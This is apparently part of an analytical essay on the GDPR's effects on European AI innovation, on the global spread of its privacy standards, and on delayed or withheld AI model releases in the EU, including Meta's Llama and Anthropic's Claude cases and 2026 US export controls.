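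The choice of patent office probably matters. Inventors tend to file at home first, so an American AI boom will show up more clearly at the American office than at the European one. The studies also define AI differently. Yoon and colleagues include computer vision, speech, planning and AI hardware, while Tomić and Dragičević count only three technical classes, covering neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning.

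Researchers also disagree about the control group. Yoon and colleagues leave out Japan, South Korea, Israel and Switzerland because their privacy laws are about as strict as the GDPR. Excluding them makes legal sense, but it removes several of the advanced economies that most resemble Europe.

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski 2025) instead counts Japan and South Korea as regulated, along with the EU. It covers large drug and biotechnology companies, which depend on patients' data, and estimates that strict privacy laws had reduced their research spending by about 39% after four years. That is hard to reconcile with the industry totals Koski cites. Between 2010 and 2022, drug research spending grew by 68% in Europe and 85% in the United States, which left Europe only about 9% below where it would have been at the American rate (1.68 / 1.85). Smaller firms cut spending more than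 large ones in Koski's data, so the laws may have reduced the average firm's spending by a much larger percentage than the industry's total.

Frey and colleagues have the most convincing design of the AI studies, because they measure exposure to the GDPR directly and start when it became enforceable. Their results suggest that the law slowed European AI patenting, but probably by much less than 10%.

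### Where the 2% figure comes from

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains roughly 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States. This figure measures something quite different from the GDPR's share of the AI gap, though people could easily confuse the two.

The gap in question concerns spending on research and development (R&D) of every kind, by companies, universities and governments. In 2021–23 it averaged 2.22% of GDP in the EU and 3.55% in the United States. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, the researchers estimated how this spending varies with six factors, one of which is the strictness of regulation. The share that each factor explains is then

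share of gap = (effect of the factor × EU-US difference in the factor) / EU-US gap in spending.

The EU spends less on R&D than the United States, by 1.33 percentage points of GDP. In the study, regulation accounts for an estimated 1.7% of that gap, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. To see why the share is so small, suppose that one more point on a regulation index lowers R&D spending by 0.1% of GDP, and that the EU scores 0.2 points higher than the United States. Regulation would then account for 0.02 percentage points, or 1.5% of the gap.

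This calculation uses the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which scores how far a country's rules restrict competition, for example through state ownership or barriers to starting a business. The index doesn't measure privacy law, so a country could adopt the whole GDPR and keep much the same score. The GDPR was also enforceable for less than a third of the period, and most R&D is unrelated to AI.

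The method could also understate the GDPR's effect. If the GDPR discouraged investors and so left Europe with fewer technology companies, the calculation would attribute that harm to two other factors instead of regulation: the size of the high-tech sector, which supposedly explains 48% of the gap, and the depth of venture capital, which supposedly explains 12%. The six shares also add up to about 155%. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the factors, so no single share should be read as a separate part of the gap.

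Their account of the timing is also doubtful. They say that the R&D gap widened gradually and did not speed up when any of the laws arrived. But the gap was 0.82 percentage points in 2005, and by their own averages it was 0.80 in 2015–17 and 1.22 in 2019–22, so nearly all the widening came after 2017. R&D spending also rose in the EU, and the gap grew mainly because American spending surged, so the timing does not make the GDPR responsible.

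Another comparison in the same paper is better evidence that the effect was small. European business R&D in digital services stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level throughout 2010–2022, with no visible drop in 2018. If the GDPR had badly damaged European software companies, that ratio would probably have fallen.

### What companies report

Companies see the GDPR as a much bigger obstacle to AI than the patent studies suggest. Martin and von Grafenstein collected surveys of German businesses by Bitkom, the digital industry's association, and by ZEW, an economic research institute. In 2024, 52% of the companies in Bitkom's survey said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year earlier. About half of that 52% said the regulation made it harder to train models with enough data. In ZEW's surveys, the share of information-sector companies that said the GDPR hindered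 or prevented their use of AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024.

Bitkom also asked companies whether the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from attempting any in the previous year. In 2019, 14% said yes. Since 2020 the figure has varied between 56% and 100%. The 100% result is implausible for a representative survey, and Bitkom lobbies for the industry. Still, the rise suggests that the burden did not fade as companies got used to the rules.

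Such answers show how many companies notice the law, but not how much innovation they lose. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, used ZEW's data to estimate the GDPR's effect on innovation among German firms. Up to 2020, the GDPR had not reduced innovation overall, but sales of products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products that were new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Small, young and knowledge-intensive firms drove this shift. Blind and colleagues think that firms found ways to improve existing products while reorganising their data. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these improvements only made old products legal.

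The GDPR may have helped some companies adopt AI by forcing them to put their records in order. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large American financial firms in which those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI. But the study covered only 11 firms, all rich enough to afford reorganising their data.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR mattered little but concluded that it significantly harms European innovation, even though they reject some of the best-known evidence of harm. For example, they doubt Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the GDPR explains why European firms stored less data than American ones. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, and an AI boom would itself increase demand for storage. Most of the measured effects are small, and the data mostly stop around 2021,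 so the case for large harm depends heavily on the surveys.

The surveys also matter for the EU's leverage. If data rules discourage a quarter or half of companies from using AI freely, Europe is a less valuable market for OpenAI and Anthropic than its size suggests.

### Draghi and Bradford on the causes

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against Europe's digital rules in a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, reports that he counted around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators across the member states. Large companies, often foreign, can afford to comply with these rules, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU. Of 147 startups founded in the EU that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 moved abroad,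 mostly to the United States. Yoon and colleagues cite an article in which Draghi wrote that the GDPR's costs had cut the profits of small European technology firms by up to 12%.

Bradford argued in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that other weaknesses matter more than digital regulation. European companies face a market divided by language and national law, and they have less access to investors willing to take large risks. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders afraid to fail. The United States has also been better at attracting talented people from abroad.

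The companies that left Europe fit Bradford's explanation better than Draghi's, at least for the GDPR. While a startup that moves from Berlin to San Francisco gains access to American investors, it must still comply with the law unless it gives up its European users. But the GDPR also made American investors less willing to fund startups that stayed in Europe, so the two explanations are partly connected.

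Data regulation and market fragmentation overlap as explanations for the gap. Draghi's 270 regulators average about ten per member state, and a startup dealing with several countries' authorities faces a divided market as well as strict rules. The GDPR was supposed to help by replacing separate national laws, but countries still apply it differently. Martin and von Grafenstein cite researchers at a German university hospital who could share very little patient data and thought Dutch and Austrian practice was more supportive.

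The market for privacy software is a useful test because the GDPR created business there rather than burdening it. Companies needed tools to track consent, map their data and answer requests for deletion, and several startups selling them became worth more than a billion dollars. Yet American firms dominate the industry, and European ones are marginal. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research that attributes this to Europe's fragmented market, limited demand and weak venture capital. European firms did not lead even in a market that their own law had created, so weaker data rules alone would probably not have made them leaders in AI.

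The evidence on talent is less clear. Tomić and Dragičević claim that AI talent flows from the United States to Europe, because American inventors appear on more European companies' AI patents than European inventors do on American companies' patents (98 against 77 in 2022). But they record where inventors live, not where they come from, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as American. They therefore cannot detect the brain drain they set out to test. The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

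Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further than Bradford and argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because they reduce uncertainty. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind this idea concerns environmental law, and the German surveys suggest that the GDPR did not reduce uncertainty. About 80% of the companies that Bitkom surveyed still named legal uncertainty as a major problem six years after the law took effect.

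### Europe's share of frontier models and computing power

Patents are a poor guide to the frontier of AI. Developers can keep their training methods secret rather than patent them, and a carmaker's patent for detecting lane markings counts as much as one for a new way to train a language model. Patent counts also reflect national patenting habits. Chinese universities hold 86% of all university AI patents and American universities 3%, according to Frey and colleagues' paper, but American university research is not that weak. The AI patent data in these studies also end by 2022, before most of the spending on frontier models.

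The gap is far larger in counts of the models themselves. According to Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 31, South Korea 5, and France, Britain and Canada one each. The French model was the EU's only entry, about 1% of the total, while OpenAI alone released 19. The counts depend on how "notable" is defined, but no reasonable definition would close a gap this large.

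The main obstacle for European AI is computing power. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Germany and France had marginal shares. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of estimates for 2025–26, puts the EU's share below 5%. The computing used to train frontier models is even more concentrated. The United States and China accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026, according to Poleg, who charts Epoch's data.

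Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a database of announced data centres, projects that Europe's AI computing capacity will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, if most of them are built. The whole world had 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The forecast includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Britain. Foreign companies may own many of the chips, since five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Microsoft owns a data centre near Paris and uses it to run OpenAI's models, that does not give France a frontier developer.

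The United States is just as far ahead in funding for computing power. MeriTalk reported that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. A European developer would need a share of that kind of investment before data rules became its biggest problem.

### How much of the gap is due to the GDPR?

No study has measured how much of the gap in frontier AI is due to the GDPR, but venture capital gives a rough sense of scale. In 2016, EU startups of all kinds raised €6.5 billion, about €33 billion less than American ones. If the GDPR had cut that funding by a quarter, which is the top of the likely range for the fall in deals, the EU would have lost €1.6 billion, or about 5% of the resulting gap. The GDPR's effect on the number of notable models would have to be enormous to explain much of the gap there. Even if it had halved the EU's output in 2025, the EU would have produced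 only two models without it, compared with America's 50.

South Korea also counts against the idea that a strict data law keeps a country away from the frontier. Yoon and colleagues rate its privacy law as equivalent to the GDPR, yet the country produced five notable models in 2025 with about a ninth of the EU's population. Switzerland, which they put in the same group, has one of the world's highest numbers of AI researchers per person. These two examples don't prove that such laws are harmless, and Korean and Swiss authorities may enforce them less strictly than EU authorities do.

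The GDPR could still have caused a large loss that averages don't show. It might have prevented a single startup that would have changed Europe's position, and no statistical study could identify a company that never existed. A small annual effect could also compound if weaker companies attract fewer engineers and investors, who then start fewer companies. But a European rival to OpenAI would have needed tens of billions of euros and a large supply of chips, and Europe was short of both for reasons that had little to do with data protection. Even without the GDPR, the EU would probably have had few frontier developers of its own through which to influence the industry.

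## Did firms and governments outside Europe adopt the GDPR's standards?

The EU has few frontier AI developers, so it has to influence companies based elsewhere. In spring 2018, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for the GDPR and applied them to users everywhere, including Americans whom the law does not protect. Rustad and Koenig's *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* describes this as part of a wider trend in which countries, some American states and the major American data companies were aligning with the GDPR. Later research partly supports this view. The largest companies did extend many of the new rights, and many countries passed similar laws, but most American websites that improved their policies kept the main benefits for Europeans.

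### What websites did for American visitors

Peukert and colleagues examined websites as they appeared to visitors in the United States. They grouped the sites by the owner's location and by whether the site had a European audience. The table shows how the number of outside web addresses each site contacted changed immediately after the GDPR took effect.

| Website's owner and audience | Does the GDPR cover its American visitors? | Outside addresses | Addresses that set cookies |
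|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign owner, EU audience | No | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign owner, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The largest cuts were on European sites, but a firm established in the EU has to follow the GDPR wherever its visitors are, so these cuts are not evidence of a Brussels Effect. The third row is better evidence, because those sites had to change only for Europeans, yet Americans saw a cut too.

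The last group made up about 62% of the sample. These sites contacted about 15 outside addresses each and cut that number by only 2.2%, which is equivalent to one site in three dropping a single address. Some owners were probably just being careful, since in 2018 nobody knew exactly when a foreign site counted as targeting Europeans. By November, these sites were contacting more outside addresses than before the GDPR.

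Johnson and colleagues looked at websites as a French visitor would see them. As described earlier, sites with a small share of European visitors made the deepest cuts, perhaps because fines depend on worldwide turnover. The law exempts sites with no European visitors, and these made smaller cuts, as we would expect if fines were the reason. But the researchers call this explanation speculation, and they had no direct evidence of the owners' reasons.

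The result shows strong compliance inside Europe but not a worldwide change. Sites used an average of 15% fewer suppliers for the French visitor, while foreign sites used 2–5% fewer for the American visitor. The samples differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that many sites kept suppliers for Americans that they had removed for Europeans.

A third team, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2026), followed European and American news sites in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* According to Johnson, for an earlier version of the study the team visited 909 news and media sites as both a European and an American user, and their results for tracking cookies largely agreed with those of the other two teams.

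### What privacy policies promised

Besides its rules on suppliers, the GDPR gives users rights, such as having their data deleted or objecting to its use. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, examined whether American users also got these rights. The study tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, including 357 popular American sites run by companies outside the EU.

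Some companies wrote separate privacy policies for Europe and the United States. Amazon revised the policy on its European sites three days before the GDPR became enforceable and left the American one unchanged. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, explained the new rights at length on its German site, while its American policy stayed the same from 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy but offered rights of access, deletion and objection only to users in the European Economic Area.

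Pinterest's policy shows why it isn't enough to measure how much a policy changed. Between April and July 2018, European policies grew by 60% and American ones by about 17%, but much of the new text in the American policies did nothing for Americans. Frankenreiter therefore used a sample of 150 American and 96 European sites whose policies people had read and scored by hand. A policy got one point for each of nine GDPR requirements it met. Seven were rights, and two concerned the legal grounds for using data.

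European sites' average score rose from 1.6 points in April 2018 to 6.1 in October. By then, American sites averaged 3.0 points for their European users and 1.2 for their American users. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met most of the GDPR's requirements for Europeans, but only 10 did so for Americans. Still, 44 sites improved their protection for Americans, while 10 reduced it.

In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) seem to find the opposite. They report that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European sites, and they think this is because following two standards costs more than following one. But a shared policy can still give American and European users different rights, as Pinterest's does, or give both groups very little. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 American sites treated both groups alike, and at least 82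 of those met no more than four of the nine requirements for either group. The 75% figure therefore shows that the documents spread, but not how many Americans can have their data deleted.

Frankenreiter interviewed privacy professionals, and all of them dismissed the idea that companies give users outside Europe GDPR rights that their privacy policies don't promise.

### Why did the largest companies go further?

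Four of the five biggest online companies chose to apply their new policies worldwide. If they did so because separating users was expensive, smaller companies should have been even more likely to do the same, since they would have to spread the cost of a second system over fewer customers. Companies with many European users should also have been more likely to adopt one standard.

Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies and found support for neither. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone equally. The model's estimated chance of equal treatment was 24% for a typical online shop with 22 million visits a month, 40% for one with 113 million, and 81% for a dating or adult site with 22 million. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the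 direction of the size effect is hard to reconcile with the cost explanation.

Dating sites presumably extended the rights because their customers care a lot about privacy. The largest companies may have hoped to reassure the public, or to convince American politicians that a new law was unnecessary. OpenAI and Google resemble these companies more than they resemble the average website, so they are more likely than most to offer European rights to everyone.

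A company that extends a right to protect its reputation can later withdraw it. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. From January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". If large companies extended the rights mainly to prevent American regulation, they would have less reason to keep them once that threat faded, and the EU's influence would depend partly on American politics.

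### How many countries followed?

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws in early 2023, according to Johnson. That was 42 more than in 2017, and the number has probably grown since.

This total is a poor measure of the GDPR's influence because 120 of those countries already had a law before the GDPR became enforceable. Some of the older laws may have followed the EU's 1995 directive, so Europe could still deserve some credit for them. The total also doesn't show which countries rewrote an old law to resemble the GDPR. Nobody seems to have produced a fair estimate, which would count those rewritten laws and any of the 42 newer laws that would not have passed without the GDPR.

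The number of laws is also a poor measure of how well they protect people. Johnson's list of countries that have passed, enforced or updated privacy laws since the GDPR includes China and Qatar as well as New Zealand and Kenya. A country can pass a privacy law without having a regulator willing to enforce it against a large company, let alone against the government.

### Did countries copy the GDPR to get European data?

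The EU gives other countries a reason to copy its law by letting firms send personal data freely to countries whose data protection it has formally judged adequate. The alternatives, such as standard contracts, can fail. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, over its handling of European users' data in the United States.

Johnson writes that these adequacy decisions encourage other countries to adopt similar laws. Yet only 14 countries and territories had one in June 2023, including Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay. If Greenleaf's count includes all 30 members of the European Economic Area, those 14 equal about a tenth of the other 132 countries in it.

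The timing also suggests that Commission approval played a limited role. The Commission had approved 11 of the 14 before the GDPR took effect. The other three were Japan, South Korea and Britain, and Britain already had the GDPR from its time as an EU member. Successful applications therefore explain very few of the 42 new laws. Other governments may have passed laws in the hope of approval, but they could equally have wanted a ready-made text or been responding to voters.

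A country that does win approval can't be sure of a large economic gain. Johnson cites research by Ferracane and colleagues, who found that adequacy decisions were associated with 6–14% more digital trade between 1995 and 2018. But the result came mainly from the decisions for the United States in 2000 and 2016, so it is weak evidence of what Uruguay or Kenya would gain. The United States also got these decisions without passing a general privacy law, because they covered only companies that signed up to certain principles. This fits the incentive theory poorly, since a government with enough bargaining power can apparently get access to European data without copying the GDPR.

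Legal scholars disagree about how much pressure the EU exerts in adequacy negotiations. Frankenreiter notes that Bradford treats adequacy as a way for the EU to push its rules abroad, whereas Paul Schwartz describes the negotiations as collaborative. Companies may also help spread the rules. An exporter that already complies with the GDPR has a reason to lobby for a similar law at home, so that its local rivals face the same costs.

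Fear of economic harm could discourage governments from copying the GDPR, and the fall in venture deals gives them some reason to worry. Evidence from news publishers is more reassuring. Lefrere and colleagues found that European news sites changed how they collected data but kept producing content and attracting readers at rates similar to American sites, and were no less likely to survive. Their comparison could miss harm to both groups, since American sites also reacted to the GDPR.

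### Brazil copied much of the law, and the United States did not

Johnson and colleagues describe the GDPR as a model for countries including Brazil, which adopted its General Data Protection Law in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR became enforceable. The Brazilian law's structure is very similar to the GDPR's. Firms need a legal ground, such as legitimate interest, to use personal data. People can see, correct and delete their data, and the law covers foreign firms that offer services in Brazil.

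Brazil's maximum fines are much lower, though. The Brazilian law as adopted set a maximum of 2% of the firm's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation. A developer that earns 2% of its worldwide revenue in Brazil would face a maximum fine there of 0.04% of its worldwide revenue, compared with 4% under the GDPR's formula. Brazil therefore left out fines based on worldwide revenue, which may have made foreign websites so careful, but its authority, like those in Europe, can order a firm to stop using data.

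US federal law follows a different model from the GDPR, treating privacy as largely a matter between a company and its customers. The company publishes a policy, people accept it by using the service, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company breaks its promises. In the EU, customers cannot sign away their basic rights.

Individual states have gone further, and nine had comprehensive privacy laws by June 2023. Scholars disagree about whether these laws copied the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues say it served as a model for several of them, while the legal scholars Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, quoted by Frankenreiter, think it mostly changed how American companies behave rather than American law. California's law shows how both views can be partly right. It lets people see their data, delete it and stop its sale, which resembles the rights Europeans have, but it doesn't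 require a firm to have a legal ground before collecting the data. An AI developer gathering web text under California's law therefore doesn't have to meet anything like the GDPR's legitimate interest test.

### Default settings and tracking

Most people never change a default setting, so defaults affect far more users than rights that people must ask to exercise. The GDPR's effect on defaults was more regional. In April 2018, Facebook said it would use face recognition only for people who had turned it on. That was true in Europe, but the feature was already on for many Americans. Amazon's revised European policy suggests that it stopped email tracking in Europe, but Amazon made no matching change to its American policy.

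Facebook's statement still had consequences in the United States, where the discrepancy became part of the case that the company settled with the FTC for $5 billion in 2019. An American agency can thus enforce a promise that a company makes worldwide because of a European law, even if the agency could not have demanded the promise itself.

American technology companies may have done more than the GDPR to limit tracking outside Europe. On foreign sites without a European audience, the use of tracking cookies had returned to its old level by October 2018. It then fell in all four groups of sites that Peukert and colleagues studied, at about the time that Apple and Firefox released browsers that restricted such cookies. The researchers can only speculate that the browsers caused the fall. In April 2021, Apple also began requiring apps on its devices to ask permission before tracking people,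 and this rule applied to developers both inside and outside Europe. Johnson sees such changes as a response to growing pressure from regulators, so the GDPR may have contributed indirectly.

Internal procedures probably spread more easily than defaults. A company that has appointed a data protection officer and worked out where it stores personal data is likely to use the same staff and records for its other customers. Jones and Kaminski, cited by Frankenreiter, make this argument. But privacy policies rarely reveal such procedures, so nobody has measured how far they spread.

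The GDPR's wording, paperwork and many of its legal rights spread much further than its limits on tracking, probably because adopting them cost companies less. A deletion form is cheap to offer when few people use it, but turning tracking off by default for everyone deprives a company of data it could use or sell. The same is likely true of chatbots. Developers would lose very little by offering all users a form to object to the use of their data, but if Europe banned training on conversations, they would have a strong reason to comply only there.

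## Do developers delay or withhold AI models because of data rules?

A developer that doesn't want to adapt a product to European data rules can launch it later in Europe than elsewhere, or not launch it there at all. To measure how often this happens, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compared the dates when 375 large language model releases reached the EU, the UK and the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The release counts in the table are calculated from the study's percentages.

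| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number of releases | 41 | 26 |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |

The study reports 68 delays and non-releases in total. This is about the sum of the EU and UK figures, so the researchers seem to have counted a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. If so, the number of different models is between 41 and 68, and close to 41 if most of the models affected in the UK were also affected in the EU.

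The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. At most 26 of these are British, so at least 30 are among the EU's 41. Regulation was therefore the main reason for delaying or withholding between 8% and 11% of all releases in the EU. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* goes too far in blaming data protection rules for the full 11% and for stalling the adoption of AI. Some of those cases had other causes, and the study counts releases, not how many people or companies use AI.

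The 11% combines short delays with models that never arrived, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model available. The study used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to identify the leading model at each point. British users never had to wait for the leading model, while EU users waited once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. That wait makes up about 2.4% of the eight years.

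### How reliable are the causes?

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They consider data protection law the main regulatory barrier, especially where it affects training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports their warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Nine cases mainly had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and three remain unexplained.

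Public sources may exaggerate the role of regulation because companies have reasons to blame it. Davies (2024), in *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't be coming*, quotes two policy analysts who thought withholding products could be a way to pressure EU lawmakers. One of them, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the companies had long wanted the EU to remove or simplify their obligations. Blaming the law is also less embarrassing than admitting a product isn't ready or the company is short of chips.

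Companies could also understate the role of regulation, because a developer is unlikely to announce that its product would break the law. When OpenAI kept a voice feature out of the EU in 2024, its spokesperson told Davies only that Europe was a key region and that the company was committed to working with European institutions, which left outsiders to guess the reason.

Regulation would still be the main cause of at least half the delays even if the researchers were wrong about 22 of the 56 cases. The share due to the GDPR is less certain, because journalists and companies often treat European regulation as one thing. Fortune (2025), for example, blamed Europe's laws for the late launches of Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. But Apple said it was holding back its features because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that would have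 made it open its systems to other companies.

The EU has had worse access to AI models than Britain, even though Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The text of the law alone therefore can't explain the difference. Neither can market size, since developers who put the largest markets first would have made Britain wait longer. The researchers think the EU fared worse because its authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. This is plausible, but language may also explain part of the difference, because a product that works well only in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU.

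### Which models came late, and when?

The overall figure of 11% is a poor guide to how often OpenAI, Google or Anthropic delay or withhold models in the EU, because Meta had the highest rate of delays of the four companies. If Meta accounted for a quarter of the releases, for example, the other three delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs.

Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models. This makes sense under a law about personal data, because a face or voice can identify someone who is never named, and developers can delete email addresses from text more easily than they can remove people from video. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Britain in the autumn of 2024, while EU users were still waiting. Its video generator Sora was unavailable in both Britain and the EU in January 2025, according to Fortune. Davies suggested that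 the GDPR may have delayed the voice feature because the law requires a review of some products before launch. However, that requirement applies only to high risks that the company cannot reduce.

Delays became less common over time, and the study found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. At their average pace in previous years, the four companies would have released about 20 models in those months. If each model had an 11% chance of being delayed in the EU, the chance of no delays would be about 10% (0.89²⁰). The companies probably released more, which would make that chance even smaller, so the improvement is unlikely to be just luck.

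The researchers offer two explanations. AI companies have become more commercial, with larger compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators have also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The second explanation suggests that much of the earlier problem was uncertainty about the GDPR. The venture capital studies also attributed the loss of American investment to this uncertainty.

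### Claude 3 Opus reached developers before the public

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and European software companies could build it into their products through the programming interface (API) the same day. The web app did not open to EU users until 14 May, when it launched along with the iPhone app and a plan for business teams, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic launches its Claude assistant in Europe* (2024). The Decoder reported that until then, people in the EU could reach Claude only through the API or a VPN, which can hide a user's location.

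The same model was already available through the API, so the web text Anthropic trained it on can't have caused the delay. If data protection was the reason, the problem must have been the consumer service. A company that uses the API normally decides which of its customers' data to send and carries much of the legal responsibility for it. When Anthropic runs its own chatbot, it deals with the public directly and has to answer people's requests to access or delete their data.

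According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, around the time of the launch the company made its Irish subsidiary the data controller (the company legally responsible for personal data) for users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. It also changed its default period for keeping data to 30 days. The notice limits the first change to those countries but mentions no region for the second, so Americans may have got the new retention period too. If they did, and the GDPR prompted the change, this would be a small Brussels Effect.

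Anthropic did not say that data rules delayed Claude's arrival in Europe. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* mentions media reports that blamed stricter data protection rules, but the company may also have needed time to prepare customer support or test the app in other languages. British users had no such wait, although much the same data law protected them.

This case also shows that one decision can appear in the data as several delays. Anthropic had never offered the web app in the EU, so its decision to keep the service out affected every model it released in the meantime. The 68 cases therefore probably reflect fewer than 68 decisions.

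### Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU

In July 2024, Meta said it would soon release a version of its Llama model that could handle images, video and audio as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta still planned to offer a text-only Llama in the EU and to release the multimodal version in Britain.

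Meta suggested that its problem was how long EU regulators took to interpret the GDPR, not the law itself. It had just paused plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection authority intervened. But it had also paused that training in Britain, so a lack of European training data doesn't explain why Meta withheld the model only from the EU. Meta may have expected the British regulator to answer sooner.

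The decision could also have been meant to pressure the EU. Meta was in a dispute with European regulators, and a public announcement would show politicians the possible consequences of strict enforcement. Both motives may have played a part. Regulators were slow to settle the question, since the European Data Protection Board did not publish its opinion on AI models until that December. Without Meta's internal documents, outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

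Withholding Llama harmed European businesses, whereas withholding a chatbot would mainly have harmed consumers. Meta's open licence lets other companies build products with its models, and ITPro notes that European companies would lose this opportunity too. A Berlin startup building an app that describes photographs to blind people would have had to choose another model, while a competitor in London could use Llama. The loss fell partly on the European industry that critics of the GDPR say the law has weakened.

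### American limits on European access

Developers have recently begun offering some of their most powerful models only to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers list GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples from early 2026. So although public models were not delayed in those months, Europeans could not necessarily use everything the leading companies had built.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, after researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality,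 so it shut off both versions for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models.

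After a US order restricted Mythos 5, Europeans regained access more slowly than American organisations. The US government approved a group of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers such as Cisco kept an earlier preview. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026), after Brussels had been negotiating for it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

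GovAI's researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. That seems somewhat too strong for public models, because the study was reported on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Americans lost it too, so the study's comparison with the United States would not show a delay. The conclusion holds up better for restricted models. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after Anthropic's first partners did, a longer delay than the 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in the web app. No change to the GDPR would have shortened ENISA's wait.

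The episode also shows one advantage of having a developer on a government's own territory. The US government could cut off Europeans' access to Anthropic's models overnight, whereas the EU had to negotiate for access to one of them. A European threat to ban Fable 5 would have been pointless during those 18 days, but the EU kept its leverage over OpenAI and Google because Europeans could still use their models.

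### A lost market or a changed product?

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than complying. In the earlier example, a developer earned a profit of 20 in the region and spent 3 to comply with its rule. If that profit is for one year, waiting 71 days costs about 3.9 in lost profit. A developer that knows what the law requires and can comply quickly therefore has little reason to wait. Waiting makes more sense if compliance takes time, if the developer can't tell what the authority will accept, or if it hopes the EU will relax the rule.

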